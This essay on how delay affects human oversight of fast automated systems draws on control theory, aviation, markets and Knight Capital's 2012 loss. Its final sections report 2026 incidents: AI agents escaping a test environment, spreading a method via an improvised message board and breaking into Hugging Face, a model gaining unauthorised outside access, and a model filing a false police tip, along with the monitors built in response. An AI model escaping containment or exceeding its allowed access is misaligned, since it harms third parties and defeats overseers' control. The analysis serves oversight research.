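# Delay in human oversight of fast automated systems: when correction steers and when it destabilises

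## Why a late correction can make things worse

Feedback control means repeatedly comparing a system's behaviour with a target and correcting the difference. Thermostats do this with the temperature of a house, pilots do it with aircraft, and people do it with the automated systems they supervise, many of which act far faster than any person can. But corrections take time, because someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, and the system keeps changing meanwhile.

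Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had helped to found control theory, gave an early warning about that gap in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He argued that people may lose control of their machines simply because the machines are faster. He was answering a popular view that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Wiener conceded that people may in principle come to understand any machine they make, but he warned that a fast machine can finish its task long before its makers work out what it was doing, and their criticism then comes too late to matter.

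In one of his everyday examples, a driver sees an obstacle and reacts, but the car has already hit the wall. (At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs one second to reach the brake will hit a wall 20 metres ahead before braking.) In another, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

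Wiener wrote that "human action is a feedback action", meaning that people act on information about what the machine is doing. The ability to change the machine's course is therefore useless to someone who doesn't yet know that it needs changing. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because they no longer sense the position of their body.

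### The parts of a feedback loop

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described feedback in the engineering sense in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, where the error between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next. They called this feedback negative because the signal restrains behaviour that would otherwise go past the goal.

*Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) describes a loop of this kind with a person in it. A railway signalman pulls levers that set distant signals and switches. Switches can freeze and snow can bend signal arms, so the signalman cannot assume that an order took effect. Each device therefore has a telltale in the signal tower that shows its actual position. If the position differs from the order, the signalman has to act again, which completes the *feedback loop*. The signalman is the *overseer*, the person, team or institution that observes and corrects.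 The position of the switch is the *supervised variable*, the quantity that the overseer tries to keep within bounds. The *strength of correction*, which engineers call gain, is how large a correction the overseer makes for a given error. The *total delay* is the time from a change in the supervised variable to the effect of the resulting correction, including the time spent noticing the change, deciding what to do, doing it and waiting for the result.

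An overseer may still need to make corrections even after giving the right instructions at the start. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control*, a chapter for engineering students, gives the example of a motor that turns a robot arm. If the controller never reads the arm's angle, even a flawless command can fail, because an arm that begins 10 degrees off stays 10 degrees off. Feedback removes errors of this sort, but a real sensor takes time to respond, so the controller works from a reading that is already old.

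### The same correction, one step late

Simple arithmetic shows the effect of an old reading. Suppose the supervised variable is 10 units above its target and moves only when the overseer moves it. At each step the overseer subtracts k times the error from the variable, where k is the strength of correction. With fresh information and k = 1, the overseer subtracts 10 and removes the error in one step.

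Now give the overseer a reading that is one step old:

next error = present error − k × previous error

With k still at 1, the overseer does nothing at the first step, because there was no error before the start, and the error stays at 10. At the second step the reading shows 10, so the overseer subtracts 10 and the error falls to 0. The next reading still shows 10, so the overseer subtracts another 10 and drives the error to −10. The reading then shows the earlier 0, and the overseer makes no change. When the reading shows −10, the same process begins with the signs reversed. The error goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and repeats this cycle indefinitely, because each correction is the right size for an error that is out of date.

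Engineers call it *overshoot* when a correction carries the variable past its target to the other side. *Instability* is behaviour in which errors persist or grow instead of dying away, so the endless swing at k = 1 already counts. Other strengths behave differently:

| Strength k | Error, fresh readings | Error, readings one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2, 3.2, 2.4, 1.8 | 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9, 1.1 |
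| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.3 |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6, −0.3, 0.2 | 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.3 |

At k = 1.5, the late overseer makes the error grow without limit, although the same correction strength settles it quickly when readings are fresh. At k = 0.25, the late overseer reduces the error, and by the fifth entry its error is slightly smaller than that of the overseer with fresh readings. This happens because, while an error is shrinking, an old reading is larger than the present error and so prompts a larger correction. A little extra correction shrinks the error faster, but too much causes overshoot.

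The boundaries come from assuming that the error changes by the same factor r at every step. This gives r² = r − k, whose two solutions add up to 1 and multiply to k. MIT OpenCourseWare reaches the same result for the motor. For k up to 1/4, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without crossing the target. Above 1/4, they are complex, so the error oscillates and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k per step. The swings therefore shrink when k is below 1, stay the same size when k is exactly 1 and grow when k is above 1. The error settles fastest at k = 1/4, where it roughly halves each step.

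A late overseer can also be too gentle, making corrections so weak that they hardly amount to oversight. At k = 0.05 the loop is stable, but after ten steps more than 6 of the original 10 units remain, compared with 0.1 at k = 0.25.

More delay makes it harder to choose k. At k = 0.25, a loop that doesn't overshoot with readings one step old does overshoot when they are two steps old, and its error shrinks to about 77% of its size per step instead of halving. The largest k that keeps the loop stable also falls, from 2 with fresh readings to 1 with readings one step old and about 0.62 with readings two steps old. Loops that correct continuously have a similar limit. Momentum has much the same effect as delay. When MIT OpenCourseWare's motor arm carries half of its previous movement into the next step, the best k drops from 1/4 to 1/16 and the limit from 1 to 1/2.

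James Clerk Maxwell described these behaviours in *On Governors*, an 1868 paper on the devices that hold steam engines at a steady speed. A disturbance can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing ever wider or swing ever less. A good governor allows only the two cases in which the disturbance shrinks. The late overseer described above can produce every case except steady growth, which would require an overseer who pushes in the wrong direction or a problem that grows by itself.

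### When corrections feed the swing

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a ship's steering engine in which, under certain conditions of delay, a correction that is "too brusque" makes the rudder overshoot. The next correction overshoots further the other way, and the swings widen until the mechanism breaks down. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness looks like this, and Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, which often follows an injury to the cerebellum. Patients seem normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Wiener thought that the cerebellum probably helps to keep the muscles' response in proportion, so the tremor is better evidence about overly strong corrections than about delay.

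The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) treats the pilot and the aircraft as a single feedback loop, and reproduces a flight recording from a T-38 trainer on 26 January 1960. The aircraft's automatic stabiliser had started a small, fast oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched the stabiliser off and took over. Within a cycle or so, the aircraft was pitching up and down 1.2 times a second, with accelerations of 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity) in each direction. These rose to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits. The aircraft recovered when the pilot stopped trying to correct the motion.

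Delay was only part of the problem on that flight. The council's committee put it in the most complicated of three categories, in which the behaviour of the aircraft or the pilot changes partway through. The simplest category is closer to the arithmetic above. For oscillations in that category, the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), a chapter of the same report, lists two main faults in an aircraft. One is excessive time lag, which narrows the range of strengths that a pilot can use. The other is responding too strongly or too weakly to the controls.

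The usual cure is for the pilot to relax or let go. This works because most aircraft settle down on their own, but it doesn't help a pilot who is a few feet from a runway or another aircraft. The National Research Council recounts a test of an F-14 fighter on a backup control system that moved the tail surfaces at only 10 degrees a second instead of 35. The crew knew the danger and approached a refuelling tanker in careful stages. The aircraft handled well to within about five feet of the basket at the end of the fuel hose. On contact, it began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. On a later flight that went wrong in a similar way, instruments showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds, when the task changed from holding position within feet to aiming within inches.

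In the worked example, raising k from 0.4 to 1.2 likewise makes a stable loop diverge, even though the delay is unchanged. I think this is the most worrying of the aviation findings for oversight in general, because overseers also tend to react harder when the stakes rise, and tests under calm conditions won't show what happens then.

### When the correction arrives after the harm

In Wiener's 1960 examples, the damage comes from the machine rather than from the overseer's corrections. A single delayed response is enough for his car to hit the wall, without any swinging from side to side. Human slowness plays a part in both this failure and the oscillation caused by late corrections, but the two call for different remedies.

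In the right-hand column of the table, the second number is 10 in every row. No choice of k can change it, because no information about the error has reached the overseer yet. If two steps at an error of 10 are enough to ruin the process, it will be ruined however strongly the overseer corrects. Weaker corrections stabilise an oscillating loop, but they don't prevent this failure.

Earlier information helps, and an overseer can sometimes seek it out. Wiener gave the example of driving on ice. A driver who waits for the car's ordinary behaviour to reveal the ice will discover it only when the car skids, so sensible drivers give the wheel small, quick nudges, too weak to cause a serious skid but strong enough for them to feel how slippery the road is.

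When no information can arrive in time to correct an action, the outcome depends on the aim set beforehand. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a snake's strike at a frog is probably over too fast for nerve signals to return and adjust the movement. Wiener argued similarly that when a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is good advice, but it requires foresight that the robot arm's designers lacked, and people rely on feedback largely because they seldom have such foresight.

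A single business can suffer both failures. The bottle manufacturer goes bankrupt because the news comes once and too late. A richer manufacturer who survived and kept stopping and restarting the plant based on six-month-old sales figures could alternate between glut and shortage.

Wiener concluded that man and machine work on such different time scales that they cannot work together without serious difficulties, and that similar problems arise whenever two controllers run at very different speeds, whichever is slower. This goes beyond his examples and seems too strong as a general rule. His *Cybernetics* contains a good counterexample. The controls that regulate the body's temperature and blood chemistry are slower than the ones that move a hand, but they work because few of the changes they deal with can do serious or permanent damage in a small fraction of a second. Slowness alone is therefore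 a poor guide to whether human feedback will steer a fast system or destabilise it. That depends first on how fast the supervised variable can move.

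## Choosing what to supervise and measuring how fast it changes

Whether a delay is long or short depends on how quickly the supervised variable changes. The systems scientist Donella Meadows's essay *Leverage Points* (1999) illustrates this with a shower in an old London hotel. The water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so its temperature kept swinging between hot and cold. The same delay would hardly matter when heating a swimming pool, because a pool barely warms in a minute. Power stations take years to build while demand for electricity changes quickly, and Meadows observed that almost every electricity industry swings between too much capacity and too little.

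A machine can act very often without moving the supervised variable much. A heating controller could check the temperature a thousand times a second, and the house would still take hours to cool. People who doubt that humans can oversee AI often point to the speed of a single machine action, which is different from the speed at which the supervised variable changes. An overseer therefore has to measure separately how long one action takes, how fast an error spreads, and how fast the system itself changes through updates and new capabilities.

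### How long one action takes

Timestamps measure this speed directly, as the time between an event and the machine's response. Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp used nanosecond timestamps from Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, to sort traders by how soon after a trade they reacted. In *From Speed to Stability*, Taibi put the fastest reactions at a few microseconds (millionths of a second).

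People are more than a hundred thousand times slower. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) noted in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, noticing and physically reacting to something takes at least a second. The physicists searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves too fast for a person to react to. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose by the same criteria. They found 18,520 such events, a dozen or more per trading day, some of them over in 25 milliseconds.

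The pattern of events also changed near the limits of human reaction time. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, with many small moves and a few large ones, as in slower markets. The power law stopped fitting when the data included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues, who published a version of the work in *Scientific Reports* in 2013, proposed that markets enter an all-machine phase at these speeds. Fast algorithms have to be simple, so in their model many end up with the same strategy and crowd into the same trades.

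Later research has weakened that explanation. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. They compared these with events from 2007 and 2008, when people still did more of the trading, and saw similar patterns. The most likely cause was a brief shortage of standing orders, which lets a modest purchase or sale move the price a long way. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events, and the largest jumps tended to occur when trading volume was low. Without full records of the standing orders, they could not rule out other causes.

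Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, likewise found no evidence that high-frequency traders trigger extreme price shocks, although these traders worsened the shocks by adding to the imbalance between buying and selling. They warned that the results depend heavily on how researchers identify a shock.

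Machine speed explains why nobody can intervene in a 25-millisecond crash, but it doesn't explain well why the crash happens. Human reaction time is only the shortest possible delay. A trader may need one second to react, but a regulator needs far longer to change a trading rule, and even the five-minute Flash Crash of May 2010 was too quick for that. A regulator can hope to supervise the number or severity of such events over months and years.

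### How fast an error spreads

To measure the spread of an error, an overseer chooses a harm to count, such as money lost or wrong decisions, and counts it at different times. If each minute adds about the same amount, the useful figure is loss per minute. The trading firm Knight Capital, for instance, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012, or roughly $10 million a minute. If the count instead grows by the same factor in each interval, the useful figure is the *doubling time*, the time in which a self-growing quantity doubles if nobody intervenes:

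doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln (later count ÷ earlier count)

Suppose a coding assistant copies a faulty line into other programs, and the number of faulty programs rises from 40 to 160 in six hours. If the growth is exponential, the number doubles every three hours. A third count is needed to check whether it is exponential. After another six hours, linear growth would give 280 faulty programs and exponential growth would give 640.

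A cluster of events can develop much more slowly than any single event in it. Henrichs and colleagues found that ultrafast price events come in clusters, and that a day with several of them often precedes similar days. An exchange supervisor who cannot stop any single event may still have time to respond to the cluster.

But averages can hide how suddenly a cluster begins. Of the 1,461 events in 2021, 492 fell on 28 January, 444 of them in American Airlines stock, during a short squeeze, when investors who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. An overseer should therefore look for the fastest plausible movement as well as the usual one.

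### How fast the system itself changes

An overseer can begin by using release dates to estimate how fast models change. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and by October 2026 it had also released at least GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. After Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic released at least five more models by October 2026 (Opus 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5, and Fable 5.0 and 5.1), or about one every two months. But some releases change much more than others, and the time between releases doesn't measure that.

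Repeating a fixed test on each new model gives a better idea of how much has changed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every participant, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the best human attempt needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model had a *compute multiplier* of 2.

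Jaffe and Sherburn found the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the multiplier against each leading model's release date, so that a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line. A single line fitted poorly, but two lines meeting at the release of GPT-5.2 fitted well, with a doubling time of 14 months before that date and 3.0 months since. An overseer who fitted a single line to the whole period would have underestimated how fast the multiplier had grown recently.

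When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores from the same runs, ignoring how much computing each model had used, performance relative to the expert doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. If an overseer takes six months to respond, the compute multiplier quadruples in that time at the recent rate, while the final score rises by about a third. The growth ranges implied by the study's 95% intervals are wide but don't overlap: 2.3-fold to nearly 12-fold for the multiplier, and 15% to 64% for the final score.

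The difference likely arises because progress slows within a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small improvement, a model that finishes only slightly higher may have passed the expert's final score in half the time. For someone worried about how soon AI will speed up AI research, the multiplier is the more useful measure because it shows how much further a given supply of chips will go. The final score is more useful for judging how good a result a laboratory can get from a fixed budget.

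Neither measure covers research as a whole. The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, and the models did not have to choose which problems were worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submissions, and it found no truly new component in any of them, so progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. They also hid the scoring method on four tasks, which roughly halved the multipliers of the two models they tested. Because the two drops were similar, they gave no evidence that the doubling time would differ.

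### When changes come faster than responses

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the comparison between changes and responses into a simple inequality, which they call *control lag*:

τ_capability < τ_response

Here τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ_response is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. If consequential releases come every two months and a review takes three months, the inequality holds.

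Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this does not establish that safeguards fail or that the gap between capability and control is widening. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Showing that the gap is widening would require measuring capability and control on a common scale and finding that capability grows faster. Nobody has such a scale, and rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 would not create one. Protection could also remain adequate for a while as the gap widens, and a constant gap might already be dangerous.

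When reviews take longer than the interval between releases, the delay also depends on how the overseer organises them. If there is a release every two months and each review takes three, an institution that can run reviews side by side is always one or two releases behind, but falls no further back. If a single team reviews the releases one after another, the first result comes three months after release, the second four months and the third five, and the wait keeps growing.

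A system can also be dangerous when the inequality does not hold. If a developer releases one model a year and the overseer responds within three months, there is no control lag in this sense, but a bad release could still do all its damage in the first week.

### One system at several speeds

A hypothetical bank's fraud detector checks 2 million card payments an hour, nearly all of them legitimate, and decides on each in 50 milliseconds. The bank's fraud team needs three days to notice a problem in the figures, decide what to do, correct the model and see the result. The detector normally wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate payments, and the bank wants to keep that figure below 0.3%.

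| What the team tries to control | Speed | What happens in three days | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment decision | 50 milliseconds | 144 million decisions | No |
| Share wrongly blocked, as customers' habits change | Rises 0.01 percentage points a week | Rises by about 0.004 points | Yes |
| Share wrongly blocked, after a faulty update | Jumps to 5% at once | About 7 million payments wrongly blocked | No |
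| Losses through a new loophole | Double every 12 hours | Daily losses grow 64-fold | No |

The team cannot review each decision, but it can easily manage the slow drift in the share of payments wrongly blocked. At 0.01 points a week, the share would take ten weeks to reach the bank's limit, more than 20 times the team's delay. After a faulty update, the share changes much too fast for the team, even though the detector still takes 50 milliseconds per payment. The bank therefore needs to ask what could disturb the share and how fast each disturbance would move it.

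### False alarm and false comfort

Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI-governance company Holistic AI, makes the argument from single actions in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He points out that AI systems make millions of decisions per second and concludes that people cannot meaningfully supervise them at that speed. He is right that nobody can approve the decisions one by one. But he dismisses weekly reviews and sampled audits on the grounds that AI systems "evolve thousands of times per second", which confuses making a decision with changing the system that makes it. The bank's detector makes more than 500 decisions a second, yet a weekly review would catch its slow drift in time, so a bank that accepted Kazim's argument might give up a human check that works.

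Watching a variable that moves too slowly causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a fault makes the detector block 5% of legitimate payments for one hour. That is about 100,000 payments, but the monthly average rises only from 0.2% to about 0.21%. A manager who saw only that average would think the month had been normal. Closing share prices can mislead in the same way, because a stock can crash and recover within the day, even though some investors sold at the bottom.

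Fast events might also affect slower variables. Johnson and colleagues found that the ten stocks with the most ultrafast events all belonged to financial institutions, which were at the centre of the 2008 crisis. They suggested that the ultrafast events and the crisis were connected, and that rules designed for one timescale could cause problems on the other. The evidence is only a correlation, which a shortage of willing traders during the crisis could explain. Still, it is a reason to be careful about dismissing fast events just because slower measures look healthy.

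Watching the wrong variable can even encourage the harm. Meadows points out that fish become more expensive as they become scarce, so a fleet owner who watches the price sees a reason to buy more boats while the fish population collapses. The population would be a better guide, but the rate at which it declines can also change. According to Meadows, traditional controls on fishing were sufficient until technologies such as radar spotting and drift nets allowed a few fleets to wipe out the fish. A regulator relying on the old rate of decline would have expected far more time to act than it had.

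## Measuring how late the overseer's correction arrives

An overseer has to find out how long a correction takes, as well as how fast the supervised variable moves. The total delay has four parts. The *recognition lag* runs from the change in the variable until someone responsible for it notices. The *decision lag* runs from then until that person or institution settles on a correction. The *implementation lag* is the time needed to carry out the correction, and the *effect lag* is the time the variable then takes to respond.

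Five timestamps are enough to measure all four lags. Suppose the bank's faulty update goes live at noon on Monday. An analyst notices the blocked payments at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, a manager approves a repair at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, engineers install it by 2 p.m. that day, and the share of wrongly blocked payments falls back below the bank's limit at noon on Thursday. The lags are 30, 14, 6 and 22 hours, which add up to the team's three days.

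The first and last of these times are the hardest to measure. If nobody notices the fault when it begins, someone has to work out the start time from logs afterwards. A team that starts the clock at the alarm leaves out the recognition lag. The final time depends on what counts as a response. The blocked share might start falling within an hour but take 22 hours to get below the limit, so the team should choose one criterion and keep to it.

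The lags add because each step usually needs the result of the one before. Halving the installation time would save this team 3 hours out of 72, while halving the recognition lag would save 15. But if steps overlap, as when the engineers prepare a repair while the manager is still deciding, the total delay is shorter than the sum of the lags.

### Inside and outside lags

The method comes from economics, where governments and central banks try to steady an economy using statistics that arrive late. Milton Friedman, in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), split the delay into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Economists later grouped these into two lags. The *inside lag* is the time the government or central bank takes to recognise the need, decide and implement the decision. The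 *outside lag* is the time the economy takes to respond. A government can shorten its inside lag by reorganising itself, but the outside lag depends mostly on how households and firms behave.

Monetary policy has a short implementation lag but a long outside lag, which is the time it takes to affect the economy. In April 2021 US consumer prices were 4.2% higher than a year earlier, well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target (which uses a slightly different index). Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell stopped calling this inflation "transitory" on 30 November, and the Federal Reserve first raised interest rates on 16 March 2022. Recognition therefore took about seven months, the decision three and a half months and implementation a day.

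Estimates of the outside lag vary widely. Tomas Havranek and Marek Rusnak, in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (2013), pooled 67 published studies and found that prices took 29 months on average to show their largest response to a rate rise. Taeyoung Doh and Andrew Foerster of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City suggested in 2022 that the lag had shortened since 2009, perhaps to about a year, though their estimates were uncertain. Central banks now announce their plans, so the effect can begin before the rate changes. The average US 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 3.1% at the end of 2021 to about 4.2% in the week of the first rate rise. Adding the four lags would therefore overstate the delay in that episode.

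Fiscal policy, which works through taxes and public spending, can be slow at different stages. The US recession of 2007 to 2009 began in December 2007, but the committee of economists that dates American recessions did not announce it until 1 December 2008. Congress had already passed a first stimulus in February 2008. The larger American Recovery and Reinvestment Act took about three weeks from introduction to signature in early 2009, but implementation was much slower. The Congressional Budget Office expected less than a quarter of the Act's $787 billion cost to fall before the end of September 2009.

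In 2020, by contrast, the first pandemic payments reached bank accounts within about three weeks of the law being signed on 27 March. Scott Baker and colleagues tracked households' transactions and found that spending rose within days of a payment. The fiscal lag therefore depends on the type of spending, and a construction project can take a year or more longer to arrive than a cheque from the same legislature.

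### Why an average delay is not enough

Friedman also found that such delays vary widely. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he reported that growth in the money supply peaked an average of about 16 months before business activity, with a range of 6 to 29 months. Critics objected that comparing a growth rate with a level exaggerates the lag, because the growth rate of anything that rises and falls peaks before its level does. That objection affects the average more than the spread. A central bank that planned on a 16-month lag would have been wrong by 10 months in one cycle and 13 in another.

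Suppose a company's oversight team notices nine faults after one day each and a tenth after 20 days. The average delay is 2.9 days. If the company can survive a fault for only ten days, the average looks safe, but the tenth fault would ruin the company.

Variable delay also makes it harder to choose how strong the correction should be. In the earlier example, a strength of 0.7 is stable when readings are one step old but produces growing swings when they are two steps old. An overseer who tuned the loop to the average delay could lose control during a run of longer delays.

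The delay is often longest when the variable is moving fastest, because a sudden fault can overload the people and tools that are supposed to deal with it. Delays measured on quiet days won't reveal this, so a useful record includes the longest delays and the conditions at the time.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading loss on 1 August 2012 shows the four lags in practice. The details come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, which set out its findings against the firm in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

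Knight had an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. Starting on 27 July, its technicians installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the switch that turned on the old function. When orders with that switch set reached the eighth server, the server kept sending out smaller orders long after the original ones had been filled.

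Knight could have caught the mistake before trading began. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the open, a lead time almost twice the length of the incident.

Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. They quickly recognised that something was wrong but took much longer to find out what. The account mixed positions from several sources. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also fell behind in heavy trading and gave inaccurate reports.

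Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old version was the defective one, so this repair, a common remedy when a system fails on launch day, caused those seven servers to start the same runaway orders as the eighth. The correction went in the wrong direction, and more recent position data would not have fixed it.

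The SEC's order does not give times for the attempted repair, so the 45 minutes cannot be divided exactly. But the SEC did find that Knight could have decided much earlier to disconnect the router. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They had to diagnose the fault to repair the router, but to disconnect it they only had to know that it was doing something badly wrong, which senior staff knew when the market opened.

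By the time the orders stopped, the router had sent more than 4 million of them to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC's (2013) press release. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The effect lag depends on whether an overseer is supervising the orders or the positions. Disconnecting the router stops the orders at once, but the firm still has to get rid of its positions, and prices can move against it while it does.

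Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate and all passed through that account, they exceeded the limit in less than a second, too fast for any person to act. But a person could have acted within five minutes. At an average loss of about $10 million a minute, stopping the orders after five minutes instead of 45 would have saved roughly $400 million.

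Knight had also had an earlier warning, which left it much more time to act. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved. It had almost ten months to ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too, but it did not, so the trouble here was a narrow correction rather than a long delay.

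### Two AI incidents of July 2026

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

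Fortune does not say when Anthropic found the tip, so the right remedy is unclear. The company needs better monitoring if it took 80 days to find the tip, but faster disclosure if it found the tip in the first week. Either way, the whole period counts as recognition lag for the police.

The delay did little damage. The police checked the website's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the company was still changing its training in October to make such behaviour less likely, so the total delay in correcting the behaviour, as opposed to this one tip, was longer than 81 days.

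Another incident at the company had a longer recognition lag, of about seven months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and disclosed three on 30 July, but the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

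Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The recognition lag is close to zero for behaviour it catches but could still be months for anything it misses, so an average would not describe either case.

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, has a fuller record. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the agents got out of their closed environment and broke into the platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls it a multi-day hack. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, except 16 and 17 July, which come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on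 rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents take over an internal software server at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take the server offline that day |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different weakness |
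| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the breach and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Recognition took eight days from 11 July. OpenAI took one more day to establish that its own agents were responsible, and it decided on a response and began containment the same day. By then the breach had been over for a week. Events during the breach had moved much faster. Forlini quotes METR as finding that hundreds of agents were using one agent's method within hours.

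The result is different if we measure from 26 June and take the supervised variable to be whether agents stay inside their test environment. An alert came the next day, and the responders correctly traced it to the test. They let the test continue, and OpenAI took the server offline eight days later. In this earlier period, the decision lag was the long one. OpenAI had a working alarm in June and did not stop the test. Someone who studied only the dates from 11 July onwards would miss this and probably recommend better alarms.

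Even earlier, around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see in early July how significant the agents' communication was. Recognition by one team is of little use if the people who can stop the test don't hear about it or don't understand it, so the recognition lag is best measured up to the point when the news reaches someone with the authority to act.

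Hugging Face noticed the breach sooner than OpenAI did. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection and response to earlier that week, so its recognition lag was at most five days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days.

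OpenAI has planned a similar change. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that staff will get an alert within 30 minutes when monitoring detects a problem, and that the work will pause automatically if the problem is unresolved. The pause may matter more than the alert, because it would have applied on 27 June, when OpenAI had its alert but continued the work.

### Reporting deadlines and the time it takes to make a law

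Legislatures have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents quickly. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "without undue delay", which a voluntary code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

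Making these laws took much longer than any of the deadlines in them.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Duties begin | Proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
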